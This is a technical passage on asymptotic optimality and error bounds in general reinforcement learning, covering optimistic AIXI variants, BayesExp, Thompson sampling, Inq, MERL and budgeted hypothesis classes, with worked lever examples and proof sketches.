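Sunehag and Hutter say that the Bayesian agent stays if γ is "only modestly high". With equal weights this means a γ between about 0.84 and 0.93. Below that range, staying is optimal in both environments, and above it the Bayesian agent goes too. Preferring simpler environments does not help, since neither environment is simpler than the other. (Their text swaps the names of the environments partway through. It first gives ν₁ the reward of +1, and then says that exploring would be optimal in ν₂.)

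They suggest adding a third environment to the mixture, with a very high reward in s6. If that reward is 3 and each environment has a weight of one third, going is worth about 4.4 under the mixture. The Bayesian agent then goes even though the third environment is false, and on arrival it learns which of the other two is true.

### When dominating beliefs are enough

This idea leads to a theorem. Suppose that ξ dominates μ and that, with probability 1, from some time onward

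V⋆(ξ, h_t) ≥ V⋆(μ, h_t).

The agent then expects at least as much value as any policy can achieve in the true environment μ, so Sunehag and Hutter call its belief optimistic for μ. They prove that, under these two conditions and geometric discounting, the value gap of the AIXI agent based on ξ tends to zero with probability 1 in μ.

The proof is short. Let π* be the agent's policy. Because beliefs merge, there is a time after which π* is worth nearly the same in μ and in ξ, say to within ε. But π* is the optimal policy for ξ, so

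V(π*, μ, h_t) ≥ V(π*, ξ, h_t) − ε = V⋆(ξ, h_t) − ε ≥ V⋆(μ, h_t) − ε.

The first inequality follows from domination and the last from optimism. In the line example with two equally weighted environments, domination holds but optimism fails, because the value under the mixture is 0 while the value achievable in the good environment is 3.12.

A single prior that is optimistic for every possible environment is hard to find, so Sunehag and Hutter give the agent a finite set Ξ of beliefs and an optimistic decision function. Every belief in Ξ must dominate μ, but at each late time step only one needs to be optimistic for μ, and it can be a different one each time. They prove that the gap again tends to zero with probability 1.

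For example, Ξ could contain two beliefs about the line, one with weight 0.9 on the good environment and the other with weight 0.9 on the bad one. Under the first belief, going is worth about 2.2, so the optimist goes. After it reaches s6, both beliefs have all their weight on the true environment, so the value under each is exactly the optimal value.

The proof must handle an agent that may switch beliefs at every step and so never follow any one belief's plan through. Sunehag and Hutter construct an extra environment that behaves, after each history, like the belief the optimist is currently acting on. Using the Bellman equation, they show by induction that the value of the optimist's policy in this environment is at least the optimal value under any belief in Ξ. This holds because the agent only switches to a belief with at least as high an optimal value as the one it leaves. Since all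 the beliefs merge with μ along the agent's path, the constructed environment also comes close to μ there. The optimist's value in μ is therefore close to its value in the constructed environment, which is at least the optimal value in μ.

One application is to give the optimistic agent several of AIXI's universal priors, each built from a different Turing machine, such as a different programming language. Each prior dominates every computable environment. A dogmatic prior in the set does less harm than it would alone, because the agent ignores it whenever expected reward is higher under another prior. Sunehag and Hutter say that this reduces the problem of choosing a machine without fully solving it. A full solution is impossible because the agent is deterministic, and no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments under a computable discount. For any such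 set, the optimism condition must therefore fail in some computable environment.

### BayesExp

An agent can also explore for the sake of information, whatever reward it expects. Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does this by measuring how much an observation changes its weights. If the weights go from w(ν) to w′(ν), the information gain is

Σ w′(ν) · log( w′(ν)/w(ν) ),

which is zero when nothing changes. In the lever example with a weight of 0.1 on environment A, pulling the right lever settles the question and has an expected gain of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). Unpredictable rewards are not informative in themselves. If a lever pays out by a fair coin toss in every environment, the expected gain from pulling it is zero.

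BayesExp uses a sequence of thresholds ε_t that falls to zero. At each decision, it computes the highest expected information gain from any policy within the effective horizon. If this exceeds ε_t, the agent follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and checks again.

The falling threshold corrects the failure Orseau identified. In the class with actions *up* and *down*, the Bayesian agent compares a shrinking chance of a reward with a fixed loss of 0.05. BayesExp ignores that loss. As long as it keeps playing *up* in some ν_k, the weight of ν_k relative to μ does not change, so the information from trying *down* after step k stays above a fixed positive amount. The threshold eventually falls below this amount, and the agent tries *down*. Exploration still becomes rare, because an agent whose prior has finite entropy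 can gain only a finite amount of information.

Leike and colleagues report that BayesExp is weakly optimal in classes of stochastic environments, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. It can't be strongly optimal in all computable environments, because it makes no random choices. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take exploratory actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and Sunehag and Hutter reject its phases of pure exploration as irrational.

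### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a simpler method, which Thompson proposed in 1933 for bandit problems. Leike and colleagues study a version for general environments. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the lever example, environment A has a weight of 0.1, so each draw has a 10% chance of making the agent try the right lever, which takes ten draws on average.

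They prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment, without any restriction on how fast the horizon grows. The proof uses the fact that the weights settle down with probability 1 and that the weight of μ does not vanish. After enough time, a randomly drawn environment ρ will very probably make nearly the same predictions as μ about what the agent's own behaviour leads to. That behaviour includes following the optimal policies for both ρ and μ, since the agent has a lasting positive probability of drawing either of them. So ρ and μ must nearly agree about the values of both policies. Writing π_μ and π_ρ for the two policies, and ≈ for "nearly equal",

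V⋆(μ) = V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ).

The policy the agent has drawn is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, even when the agent has drawn a different environment.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each environment it draws. Leike and colleagues give an example where the safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and the agent suspects that taking a risky action twice in a row now leads to a larger reward. It never does, but the agent can't rule out that the larger reward will become available later, so it keeps drawing environments in which it is available. After the first risky action the best choice is to turn back, but the agent is committed to taking the second. Its gap from the optimal value is then at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often.

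Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step could make the agent strongly optimal under strong assumptions about the discount. They prove only that their own version is optimal in mean, which does not imply weak optimality, and they leave open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) both cite this work but describe that version as weakly optimal.

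Unlike BayesExp, Thompson sampling only tries policies that are optimal in some environment it considers possible, so it can remain ignorant about actions that could never be the best choice. It can also explore far more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. In another example from Leike and colleagues, one slot machine always pays 0.99, one of 100 others pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and, over 100 steps, loses a total of 1 relative to always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling searches for the machine that pays 1 and loses about 50. The Bayes-optimal agent never learns to play the best machine, but with γ = 0.9 its choice is sensible under the prior.

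### Inq

Cohen and colleagues designed the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) to achieve strong optimality. Like BayesExp, Inq seeks information, but at each step it decides at random whether to do so.

Inq considers plans of every length m, which Cohen and colleagues call expeditions. An m-step expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain over m steps. At each step, Inq may start a new expedition or take the next action of one that began k steps ago, for any k smaller than m. The probability of taking the action from a particular expedition is

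min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · (expected information gain of the expedition when it began) },

where η is a positive constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. For each m there are at most m expeditions, so their caps add up to 1/(m(m + 1)), and the sum of these over all m is 1.

To complete an m-step expedition by this rule, Inq has to choose it m times in a row. For m = 3, the cap on each choice is 1/36, so the probability of doing this is at most about 1 in 47,000. Other expeditions may prescribe the same actions, which makes the action sequence somewhat more likely.

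Inq's exploration dies out because its prior has finite entropy. If each step of an m-step expedition has probability p, the agent completes the expedition with probability at least pᵐ, and the expected information gain from completing it is at least p/η. The expected sum of p^(m+1)/η under the mixture, over starting times m steps apart, therefore can't exceed the entropy of the prior. Since the mixture dominates μ, the expected sum is also finite under μ, so p tends to zero with probability 1. Cohen and colleagues show that the total probability of exploring also tends to zero.

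For a fixed m, p can tend to zero only if the expected information gain does, so the agent eventually has little left to learn from even the most informative m-step plan. Because the weight of μ does not vanish, the mixture must then predict the results of every m-step plan almost as well as μ does, including plans the agent has never tried. If the horizon is bounded, some fixed m covers nearly all of the discounted value. The Bayes-optimal policy is then nearly optimal in μ, and Inq follows it at nearly every step.

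The impossibility proof for deterministic policies relies on there being a last long run of downs, and Inq escapes it by acting randomly. Suppose the true environment contains a reward that three downs would unlock. Until Inq tries them, the environments with and without the reward both keep a positive weight. This keeps the expected information gain, and therefore the probability of making the run, above some positive number, so with probability 1 Inq eventually makes it. If there is no such reward, the probability of making the run tends to zero. Inq also never commits to finishing a run, so even halfway through one it will most likely return to the Bayes-optimal action. Its value therefore stays close to the optimum, without the recurring gap of Thompson sampling. Leike and Hutter listed strong optimality as impossible in 2015, relying on the theorem about deterministic policies.

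Cohen and colleagues suspect that the result fails if the horizon grows without limit. The agent's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps, but the number of steps that matter might grow faster than the agent can learn about them. They suspect, more tentatively, that no agent with such a horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

Approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling were tested in grid worlds where one cell gives a reward with probability 0.75. On a 10 × 10 grid, all three performed about equally well over 50 simulations. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp performed similarly and Thompson sampling did worse. The likely reason is that the agents planned only six steps ahead. If Thompson sampling drew an environment with the reward further away than that, it moved at random, while the other two always had an incentive to visit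 new cells. The experiment supports seeking information as a practical method, but it can't test an asymptotic guarantee.

Occasional random actions would be much easier to compute, and Kim and Lee's model-free agent AIQI relies on them. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* notes that such simple strategies are asymptotically optimal only in a much narrower set of environments, partly because an environment may change over time.

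The table lists what each agent achieves. The positive results all assume that the agent's beliefs dominate the true environment.

| Agent | Environment class | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent, including AIXI | All computable stochastic environments | Not even weakly optimal | Any fixed prior |
| Bayesian agent with an optimistic prior | Environments for which the prior is optimistic | Strong | Optimism from some time onward; geometric discounting |
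| Optimist with finitely many priors | Environments for which some prior is optimistic at each late step | Strong | Every prior dominates the truth; geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | All computable stochastic environments | Weak | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | Any countable class of stochastic environments | In mean, but not strong | None on the growth of the horizon |
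| Inq | All computable stochastic environments | Strong | Bounded horizon; prior with finite entropy |

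## Error bounds for a finite set of hypotheses

The agents described so far may take arbitrarily long to do well. If designers can narrow the possibilities to a finite list of environments that includes the true one, they can bound in advance how many serious errors an agent makes. The candidates no longer need to dominate the true environment, but the agent now has to discard those that its experience gives evidence against.

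### ε-errors, sample complexity and regret

An ε-error is a time step at which the value gap Δ_t exceeds ε. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) defines the sample complexity of a policy as the smallest number Λ such that, in every environment of the class, the probability of more than Λ ε-errors is less than δ. For example, if the sample complexity is 300 with δ = 0.1, then in every environment of the class, the agent makes at most 300 ε-errors over its infinite lifetime with probability above 0.9.

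Regret is how much less reward the agent has collected than the best policy would have collected from the start. It adds up losses of every size, while sample complexity counts only gaps larger than ε. Regret also keeps growing after an irreversible mistake, whereas an ε-error depends only on what the agent could still achieve from its current situation.

Suppose one lever always pays 0.60 and another always pays 0.56, and an agent always pulls the second. Its gap is 0.04 at every step, so it never makes an ε-error for ε = 0.05, but its regret reaches 40,000 after a million steps. By contrast, the agent that pulls a worthless lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps, but it makes infinitely many ε-errors for small ε.

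Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, discuss both kinds of disagreement for MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps. (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", usually describes guarantees such as sample complexity bounds.) They point out that many algorithms with error bounds behave like the agent on the 0.56 lever, because they stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the optimum. In medicine, an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could still give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients, if it did so rarely enough.

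No algorithm can keep both its expected regret and its number of ε-errors low in every problem. Suppose one slot machine pays out with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.50. An algorithm with a finite error bound for a small ε must, with high probability, eventually stop playing the second machine. But if the second machine instead paid out with probability 0.60, it could still produce the results that make the algorithm stop. There is therefore some probability that the algorithm abandons the better machine and loses an average of 0.05 per step forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

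Dann and colleagues avoid this conflict by allowing a small probability of failure. Their criterion, uniform-PAC, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ the number of ε-errors stays within a bound for every ε at once, and that this bound grows at most polynomially in 1/ε. With the same probability, an algorithm that meets this criterion converges to optimal behaviour and, for the usual form of the bound, has low regret. They construct such an algorithm for restarting MDPs with finitely many states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) credits this work with showing that error counts and regret are two views of the same statistical problem.

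### What a finite bound adds

If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, its gap eventually stays below ε, so in almost every run it makes only finitely many ε-errors. But the number may vary between runs and environments, with no bound the designer could know in advance. An agent that acts at random for its first trillion steps can still be strongly asymptotically optimal. A bound of 300 errors excludes this agent in any environment where acting at random loses more than ε.

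The bound limits how many errors occur, but not when they occur. If two environments look identical for the first million steps and then diverge, an agent may make its first error after a million steps of perfect behaviour. A bound for one particular ε also doesn't imply that the gap tends to zero, as the example of the agent on the 0.56 lever shows. That conclusion requires a finite bound for every ε.

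### An optimist that keeps its hypothesis until contradicted

Sunehag and Hutter start with a finite set M of deterministic environments that includes the true environment μ. Their agent works as follows:

1. Among all policies and all environments still in the set, find the pair (π*, ν*) with the highest value.
2. Follow π*, and after each step remove every environment that predicted a different observation or reward.
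3. When ν* itself has been removed, go back to the first step.

For example, let γ = 0.9 and suppose the left lever always pays 0.6. The right lever pays nothing for the first 100 steps. In environment A the right lever pays 1 from step 101 onward, and in environment B it never pays. The best plan in A, pulling left 100 times and then right, is worth slightly more than 0.6, so the optimist follows it.

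If B is true, the agent pulls the correct lever for 100 steps. At step 101 it pulls right, receives nothing, removes A and pulls left from then on. It loses one reward of 0.6, which lowers its value by 0.06 just before step 101. The gap is 0.054 one step earlier and 0.049 two steps earlier. For ε = 0.05, the agent therefore makes two ε-errors, at steps 100 and 101. Step 100 counts even though the agent pulls the correct lever, because the policy's value at that step includes the effect of the wrong pull at step 101. At earlier steps the gap is below 0.05, so the agent's false belief in A does not cause an ε-error.

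### Why the agent is eventually optimal

Sunehag and Hutter prove that there is a step T from which the agent's value exactly equals the optimal value. Each time the agent abandons a hypothesis, it removes at least one environment from the set, but never the true one, whose predictions are always correct. The agent therefore changes its hypothesis at most |M| − 1 times, where |M| is the number of environments in M. After the last change, the agent follows a single policy π* forever, and its hypothesis ν* correctly predicts everything the agent observes.

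The pair (π*, ν*) remains the best for as long as ν* stays in the set. Suppose instead that the agent chose this pair at time t, and that another pair (π̃, ν̃) has a higher value at a later time s. Since ν̃ is still in the set, it correctly predicted every reward between t and s, as ν* did. The policy that follows π* until s and π̃ afterwards would then have had a higher value in ν̃ at time t than π* had in ν*, because the rewards up to s are the same and the value from s onward is higher. The agent would therefore not have chosen (π*, ν*) at time t, which is a contradiction. This argument relies on the time-consistency of geometric discounting.

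Writing π° for the agent's own policy, we now have, for every t after the last change of hypothesis,

V(π°, μ, h_t) = V(π*, ν*, h_t) ≥ V⋆(μ, h_t).

The equality holds because ν* correctly predicts all the rewards the agent will receive. The inequality holds because μ is still in the set, so the value of the best pair is at least the value of the best policy in μ. No policy's value in μ can exceed V⋆(μ, h_t), so the agent's value must equal it.

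The final hypothesis may still be wrong about the results of actions that the agent never takes. These errors do not reduce the value the agent achieves, because no other policy would achieve a higher value in the true environment.

The agent is deterministic and strongly optimal, which no agent can be for the class of all computable environments. This is possible here because a finite set contains only finitely many hidden rewards, and the optimistic agent pursues each one for as long as the plan to get it has the highest value.

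Sunehag and Hutter also consider a liberal agent, which chooses the best pair afresh at every step, whereas the conservative agent keeps its hypothesis. Since an uncontradicted hypothesis remains among the best, the liberal agent can switch only between pairs with exactly the same value. Sunehag and Hutter prove that it, too, is eventually optimal.

### Counting the errors

The same reasoning gives a bound on the number of ε-errors. Let ℓ be the effective horizon for the tolerance ε. If ν* survives the next ℓ steps, the agent receives exactly the rewards that ν* predicts for those steps. All later rewards together are worth at most ε, so

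V(π°, μ, h_t) ≥ V(π*, ν*, h_t) − ε ≥ V⋆(μ, h_t) − ε,

and step t is not an ε-error. Every ε-error must therefore fall within the last ℓ steps before a contradiction of the current hypothesis. Ignoring rounding, ℓ is at most ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ). If K is the number of times the current hypothesis is contradicted, the agent makes at most

K · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ)

ε-errors, where K ≤ |M| − 1.

With 11 environments and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 300 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 3,000 for γ = 0.99. Sunehag and Hutter leave values unscaled, so their formula has ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) in the numerator. Putting ε = 0.05 into it without converting ε to their scale gives 530 steps for γ = 0.9, which is the bound for a tolerance ten times stricter.

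Halving ε adds only about seven steps per contradiction to the bound when γ = 0.9. The bound holds with certainty and for every ε at once, and the agent doesn't need to know ε. The same argument limits the sum of all the gaps. When the next contradiction is m steps away, the gap is at most γ^m, so the gaps leading up to one contradiction add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). For ten contradictions and γ = 0.9, the sum over the agent's whole life is at most 100.

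In their 2012 paper, Sunehag and Hutter stated the bound with |M| in place of K. The difference can be large, because a single observation may contradict many environments. If every contradiction eliminated half of the remaining environments, 1,024 environments would allow only ten contradictions.

### Why the bound grows with the number of environments

An agent can't always eliminate several environments at once. Suppose exactly one of N levers pays 1 and the others pay nothing. There are N possible environments, one for each position of the paying lever, and a failed pull eliminates only one of them. A deterministic agent tries the levers in a fixed order, so it fails N − 1 times in the environment where the paying lever comes last. A randomised agent that never repeats a failed pull fails (N − 1)/2 times on average over all N environments, so its expected number of failures is at least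 that high in at least one of them.

With γ = 0.9, each of these failures is an ε-error for ε = 0.05, since a delay of even one step lowers the agent's value from 1 to 0.9. With 11 levers, any deterministic agent can therefore be made to commit ten errors, and the optimist commits no more than ten. Its bound of 300 is much higher because it allows for 30 errors before each contradiction. In other environments, the optimist can commit several errors before each contradiction. For example, if the paying lever starts to pay only on its sixth pull in a row, the agent has to pull each wrong lever six times in a row, and all 60 of those pulls are ε-errors.

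Linear growth is a serious limitation because the number of environments can be very large. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts give about a million combinations. If each combination is a separate environment, the bound for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 is about 30 million errors, unless the agent can use structure in the set to eliminate many environments at once.

### Stochastic hypotheses

A stochastic hypothesis usually gives every possible observation some probability, so no observation refutes it. For example, a lever that pays out with probability 0.4 can produce any sequence of wins and losses that a lever with probability 0.6 can. An agent that discards a hypothesis only when an observation contradicts it could therefore keep the 0.6 hypothesis forever, even if the true probability is 0.4.

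Sunehag and Hutter therefore compare likelihoods. Let ν(h_t) be the probability that ν gives to all the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions. The agent keeps ν only while

ν(h_t) / max_{ν′} ν′(h_t) > z,

where the maximum runs over the candidates and z is a threshold between 0 and 1. With z = 0.01, the agent drops an environment once another one makes the data at least 100 times as probable. At every step, it acts on the best pair of a policy and a remaining environment. It can't keep one hypothesis until removal, because an unlucky observation may make a stochastic hypothesis less promising than another without making it implausible enough to drop.

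The rule may remove the true environment after a run of bad luck. To bound the probability of this, consider a false environment ν and the ratio

Z_t = ν(h_t)/μ(h_t).

Z_t starts at 1 and, like the corresponding ratio for a Bayesian mixture, does not rise on average when μ generates the data. It therefore behaves like the money of a gambler whose odds are at best fair. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. In general, Doob's martingale inequality implies that the probability that Z_t ever reaches 1/z is at most z.

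The agent removes μ only if this happens for at least one of the |M| − 1 false environments. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so the truth survives forever with probability at least

1 − z(|M| − 1).

With 11 environments and z = 0.01, this is 0.9. (The last line of the published proof gives z(|M| − 1) as the probability that the truth survives, but this is the bound on the probability that the agent removes it.)

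If the agent never drops the true environment μ, its value gap tends to zero. With probability 1, for each false environment ν, either Z_t tends to zero and the agent eventually drops ν, or the predictions of ν and μ merge along the agent's path. The agent's policy therefore eventually has nearly the same value in all the remaining environments. Since the agent is optimistic and μ is among them, that value is close to the optimal value in μ, by the same argument as for an optimist with several dominating beliefs. The result falls short of strong asymptotic optimality only because it holds with probability 1 − z(|M| − 1) instead of 1.

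### What a smaller threshold costs

A smaller z makes the agent less likely to drop the true environment, but it also makes the agent keep false environments longer. Suppose the left lever pays out with probability 0.5, and the right lever pays out with probability 0.6 in a good environment and 0.4 in a bad one. The optimistic agent pulls right as long as the good environment is in its set. Each loss on the right lever multiplies the likelihood of the good environment, relative to the bad one, by 2/3, and each win multiplies it by 3/2. With z = 0.01, the agent drops the good environment once it has had 12 more losses than wins on the right lever, because (2/3)¹² is the first power of 2/3 below 0.01.

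If the bad environment is true, losses outnumber wins by 0.2 per pull on average, so this takes about 60 pulls. Each pull yields 0.1 less expected reward than the left lever, for a total loss of about 6. If the good environment is true, the agent has a roughly 0.8% chance of dropping that environment, after which it pulls left forever and loses 0.1 in expected reward per step.

| Threshold z | Excess of losses needed | Average pulls before dropping a false good environment | Expected reward lost meanwhile | Guaranteed survival of the truth among 11 environments |
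|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | About 60 | About 6 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 18 | About 90 | About 9 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 23 | About 115 | About 11.5 | 0.999 |

In this example, a more cautious threshold requires few extra pulls, since dividing z by ten adds only about 30. The agent needs more pulls when the environments are harder to tell apart. If the two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the agent needs 116 more losses than wins for z = 0.01, which takes about 5,800 pulls on average.

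Sunehag and Hutter prove only that the gap eventually becomes small under this rule. They do not bound the number of errors, though they believe that a bound like the one for returns, described next, also holds for this rule.

### MERL's test on predicted returns

Lattimore and colleagues obtained a bound for stochastic environments by testing only how much reward each environment predicts. Their algorithm, MERL, adds up the errors in each environment's predictions of discounted return over tests that start from different histories. It can't compare predicted frequencies with counts, as an agent in an MDP can, because histories never repeat.

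MERL receives a set of N environments, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. At each step, it considers the optimal policy of every remaining environment and finds the policy whose return over the next d steps is most in dispute, along with the environments that give the highest and the lowest prediction. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, d is ln(8/ε)/(1 − γ), or 51 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. What MERL does next depends on the size of the dispute:

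- If the two predictions differ by more than ε/4, it follows the disputed policy for d steps and records the return.
- Otherwise, it takes one step of the optimal policy for the first environment on its list.

Suppose the two environments predict returns of 0.7 and 0.5, and the actual return is 0.52. MERL adds 0.18 to a tally against the environment that predicted 0.7 and 0.02 to a tally against the other. If the return had been 0.45, MERL would have added 0.25 and −0.05. As long as the true environment is in the set, its prediction lies between the two extremes, so neither tally falls on average, and at least one grows on average by at least half the gap between the two predictions. If one of the two environments is the true one, the expected change in its tally is zero.

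After n tests of an environment, MERL removes it if the tally has reached

√(2n · ln(n/δ₁)),

where δ₁ is a small fraction of δ. By Azuma's inequality, a tally with no tendency to rise is unlikely ever to reach this limit, because chance fluctuations grow only about as fast as √n. A tally that rises by a steady average amount grows in proportion to n and eventually crosses the limit. MERL keeps separate tallies for disputes of different sizes and checks them at increasingly long intervals, since each check is another opportunity to remove the truth by accident.

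The hard part of the proof is that nobody can tell after a test which of the two predictions was wrong on average. An environment's tally may grow in some tests and fluctuate in others. Lattimore and colleagues show that after enough tests, at least one environment must have been wrong often enough to be removed.

When MERL is not testing, each policy it considers has nearly the same return in all the remaining environments, so it loses little by following the optimal policy for any one of them. That policy is within 5ε/8 of the optimum, counting two differences between environments of at most ε/4 each and ε/8 for the rewards beyond d steps. MERL can still make an ε-error at such a step if it is likely to start a test soon that lowers its return, just as the optimist with two levers made an error one step before its mistake. The proof limits these errors too, because if MERL were often likely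 to start a test, it would start many.

### The upper and lower bounds

Lattimore and colleagues give MERL's sample complexity as

Õ( N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N/(δε(1 − γ))) ),

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. Their values run up to 1/(1 − γ). For values between 0 and 1, one replaces their ε by ε/(1 − γ), which cancels two of the three factors of 1 − γ in the first fraction:

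Õ( N/(ε²(1 − γ)) · log²(N/(δε)) ).

Like the deterministic bound, this bound grows in proportion to the number of environments and to the effective horizon. The main difference is that 1/ε² replaces ln(1/ε), which for ε = 0.05 means a factor of 400 instead of about 3. The factor is larger because the returns are noisy. An average of n random returns typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so detecting a difference of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tests.

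The constants are very large. For 11 environments with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem's full bound is nearly 10¹⁴ steps, compared with 300 in the deterministic case. The bound shows how the number of errors grows, but a designer could not use it to decide how long to wait.

The lower bound shows that the growth is nearly the best possible. Lattimore and colleagues describe N environments with the same four states and N actions. In environment k, action k is slightly better than the others in one of the states. Each choice there acts like one pull of a lever whose payout is a whole discounted return. The agent has to find the best of N levers that differ only a little, and existing results for slot machines then imply that no algorithm has a sample complexity below the order of

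N/(ε²(1 − γ)) · log(1/δ)

in scaled values. They sketch this argument and refer to the earlier results for the details. The upper and lower bounds differ only by logarithmic factors.

This lower bound applies to the worst set of N environments. Many sets allow far fewer errors, and Lattimore and colleagues call their own bound very weak for finite MDPs, where evidence about one state counts for or against many environments at once. For some infinite sets, MERL also works if N is replaced by the number of small groups of similar environments needed to cover the set.

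MERL must be given ε in advance, and it stops testing once the remaining disagreements between hypotheses are too small to matter at that tolerance. Its performance may therefore stay slightly below the optimum forever, and its regret may grow in proportion to time.

### Combining MERL's test with optimism

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic variant keeps MERL's rule for removing environments but not its way of choosing tests. If one option is certain to give 0.9 and the estimates for a second option range from 0 to 0.3, MERL may test the second option, while the optimistic variant takes the first.

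They work out the case γ = 0, where value is the expected next reward. The agent takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining environment predicts, then finds the lowest prediction for the same action. If the two predictions differ by more than ε/4, the reward serves as a test, and the agent updates the two tallies as MERL would.

If the predictions differ by less, the agent can't be making an ε-error. The highest prediction is at least as large as the best expected reward in the true environment μ, because μ is in the set. The expected reward of the chosen action in μ is within ε/4 of that prediction, so it is also within ε/4 of the best available. Errors can therefore occur only during tests, and MERL's proof limits the number of tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent makes fewer than

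Õ( (N/ε²) · log²(1/δ) )

ε-errors. It may keep some badly wrong environments forever, if they are wrong only about actions that never look best.

Sunehag and Hutter conjectured that their agent satisfies MERL's bound for every γ between 0 and 1, but they proved it only for γ = 0. They expected the general proof to be even harder than MERL's, which was difficult even though Lattimore and colleagues had designed MERL to make it possible. One likely obstacle is that testing a predicted return takes many steps when γ is above 0. MERL follows one policy for the whole test, so it records a fair sample of that policy's return. The optimistic agent may switch policies at every step, so the return it collects need not match the return predicted for any single policy in any single environment.

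## Adding hypotheses over time

The bounds for finite sets apply only if the designer can write down every environment the agent might face. Often the designer knows only that the true environment is on an infinite list. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* points out that even the class of all computable probability measures is countable, so one list can hold all of them. But an agent that compares explicit hypotheses can work with only finitely many at once.

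Even with unlimited computing power, an optimist should not use the whole list. Suppose playing up always gives a reward of 1/2 and playing down always gives 0. The list contains this environment and, for every k, an environment where down starts to give a reward of 1 at step k. After n failed attempts at down, the environment with k = n + 1 is still consistent with experience, and in it the next attempt gives a reward of 1. An optimist with the whole list therefore plays down forever and gets no reward. With only the first 50 of these environments, it would stop playing down after at most 50 failures.

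Sunehag and Hutter therefore give the optimistic agent a finite working set of hypotheses and add to it over time. They can't offer a fixed limit on the number of errors, because no agent has a finite sample complexity for the class of all computable environments, as Lattimore and colleagues show. They aim instead to make the share of steps with errors tend to zero. They state their theorems for γ = 0, where the value of an action is its expected next reward, and then describe what changes for larger γ.

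### What the agent may discard

The hypothesis-generating function must first satisfy the Epicurean condition, named after Epicurus' principle that one should keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence. The function may add environments in any way, but it may remove one only when experience has made it implausible. A deterministic environment becomes implausible once it makes a wrong prediction. For a stochastic environment, the designer must choose a test of implausibility, such as a threshold on the likelihood ratio.

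Sunehag and Hutter impose this condition before they look for error bounds. Without it, an agent could avoid all disagreement among its hypotheses by keeping only one, however wrong that one was. It could also permanently lose the true environment, since their rule adds environments in list order and never brings back one that the agent has dropped.

### Doubt that the agent can count

An agent can't count its own ε-errors. Whether a step is an error depends on the optimal value in the true environment, which the agent doesn't know. It can, however, check whether its hypotheses agree with each other. Let π* be the optimistic policy for the current set G(h_t). Step t is an ε-inconfidence point if

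max |V(π*, ν₁, h_t) − V(π*, ν₂, h_t)| > ε,

where the maximum runs over all pairs ν₁, ν₂ in G(h_t). Write n(h_t, ε) for the number of such points so far and m(h_t, ε) for the number of ε-errors.

As with the optimistic variant of MERL, if the true environment μ is in the set and step t is not an inconfidence point, the value of π* in μ is within ε of the highest value in the set, so the optimistic action can't be an ε-error. The argument also works if the set lacks μ but contains an environment that is optimistic for μ, as long as the value of π* in μ is close to its value in the set.

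An inconfidence point need not be an error. If one hypothesis predicts 0.9 for the right lever and another predicts 0.1, the agent pulls the right lever despite the disagreement, and this is the best action if the first hypothesis is correct. Conversely, if the true hypothesis is not yet in the set, all the hypotheses may agree and be wrong.

### The budget rule

The designer chooses a finite initial set, a tolerance ε and a budget function N(t) that grows without limit. After each step, the agent updates its set as follows:

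1. Remove the environments that fail the exclusion test.
2. Compare the number of inconfidence points so far with N(t).
3. If the number is below N(t), add the next environment on the list. Otherwise, add nothing.

An agent whose hypotheses often conflict thus has to resolve those conflicts before it takes on more.

For example, suppose that lever 1 gives a reward of 0.5 in every environment. In the first environment on the list, every other lever gives 0. In the kth environment, for k ≥ 2, lever k gives 1 and the remaining levers give 0. The agent starts with only the first environment, and its budget is √t, rounded down.

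At step 1, the agent adds the second environment, which disagrees with the first about lever 2. The agent pulls lever 2, gets nothing and drops the second environment. It has now had one inconfidence point, so it must wait until the budget reaches 2, at step 4, to add the third environment. It adds the fourth at step 9, and between these tests it pulls lever 1.

If the 100th environment is the true one, it enters the hypothesis class at step 99², or 9,801. Lever 100 would have given a reward of 1 at every earlier step, so all of those steps are errors, but only 98 of them are inconfidence points.

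This agent has no separate exploration phases. It explores when a newly added environment predicts more reward than the others do.

### Deterministic environments

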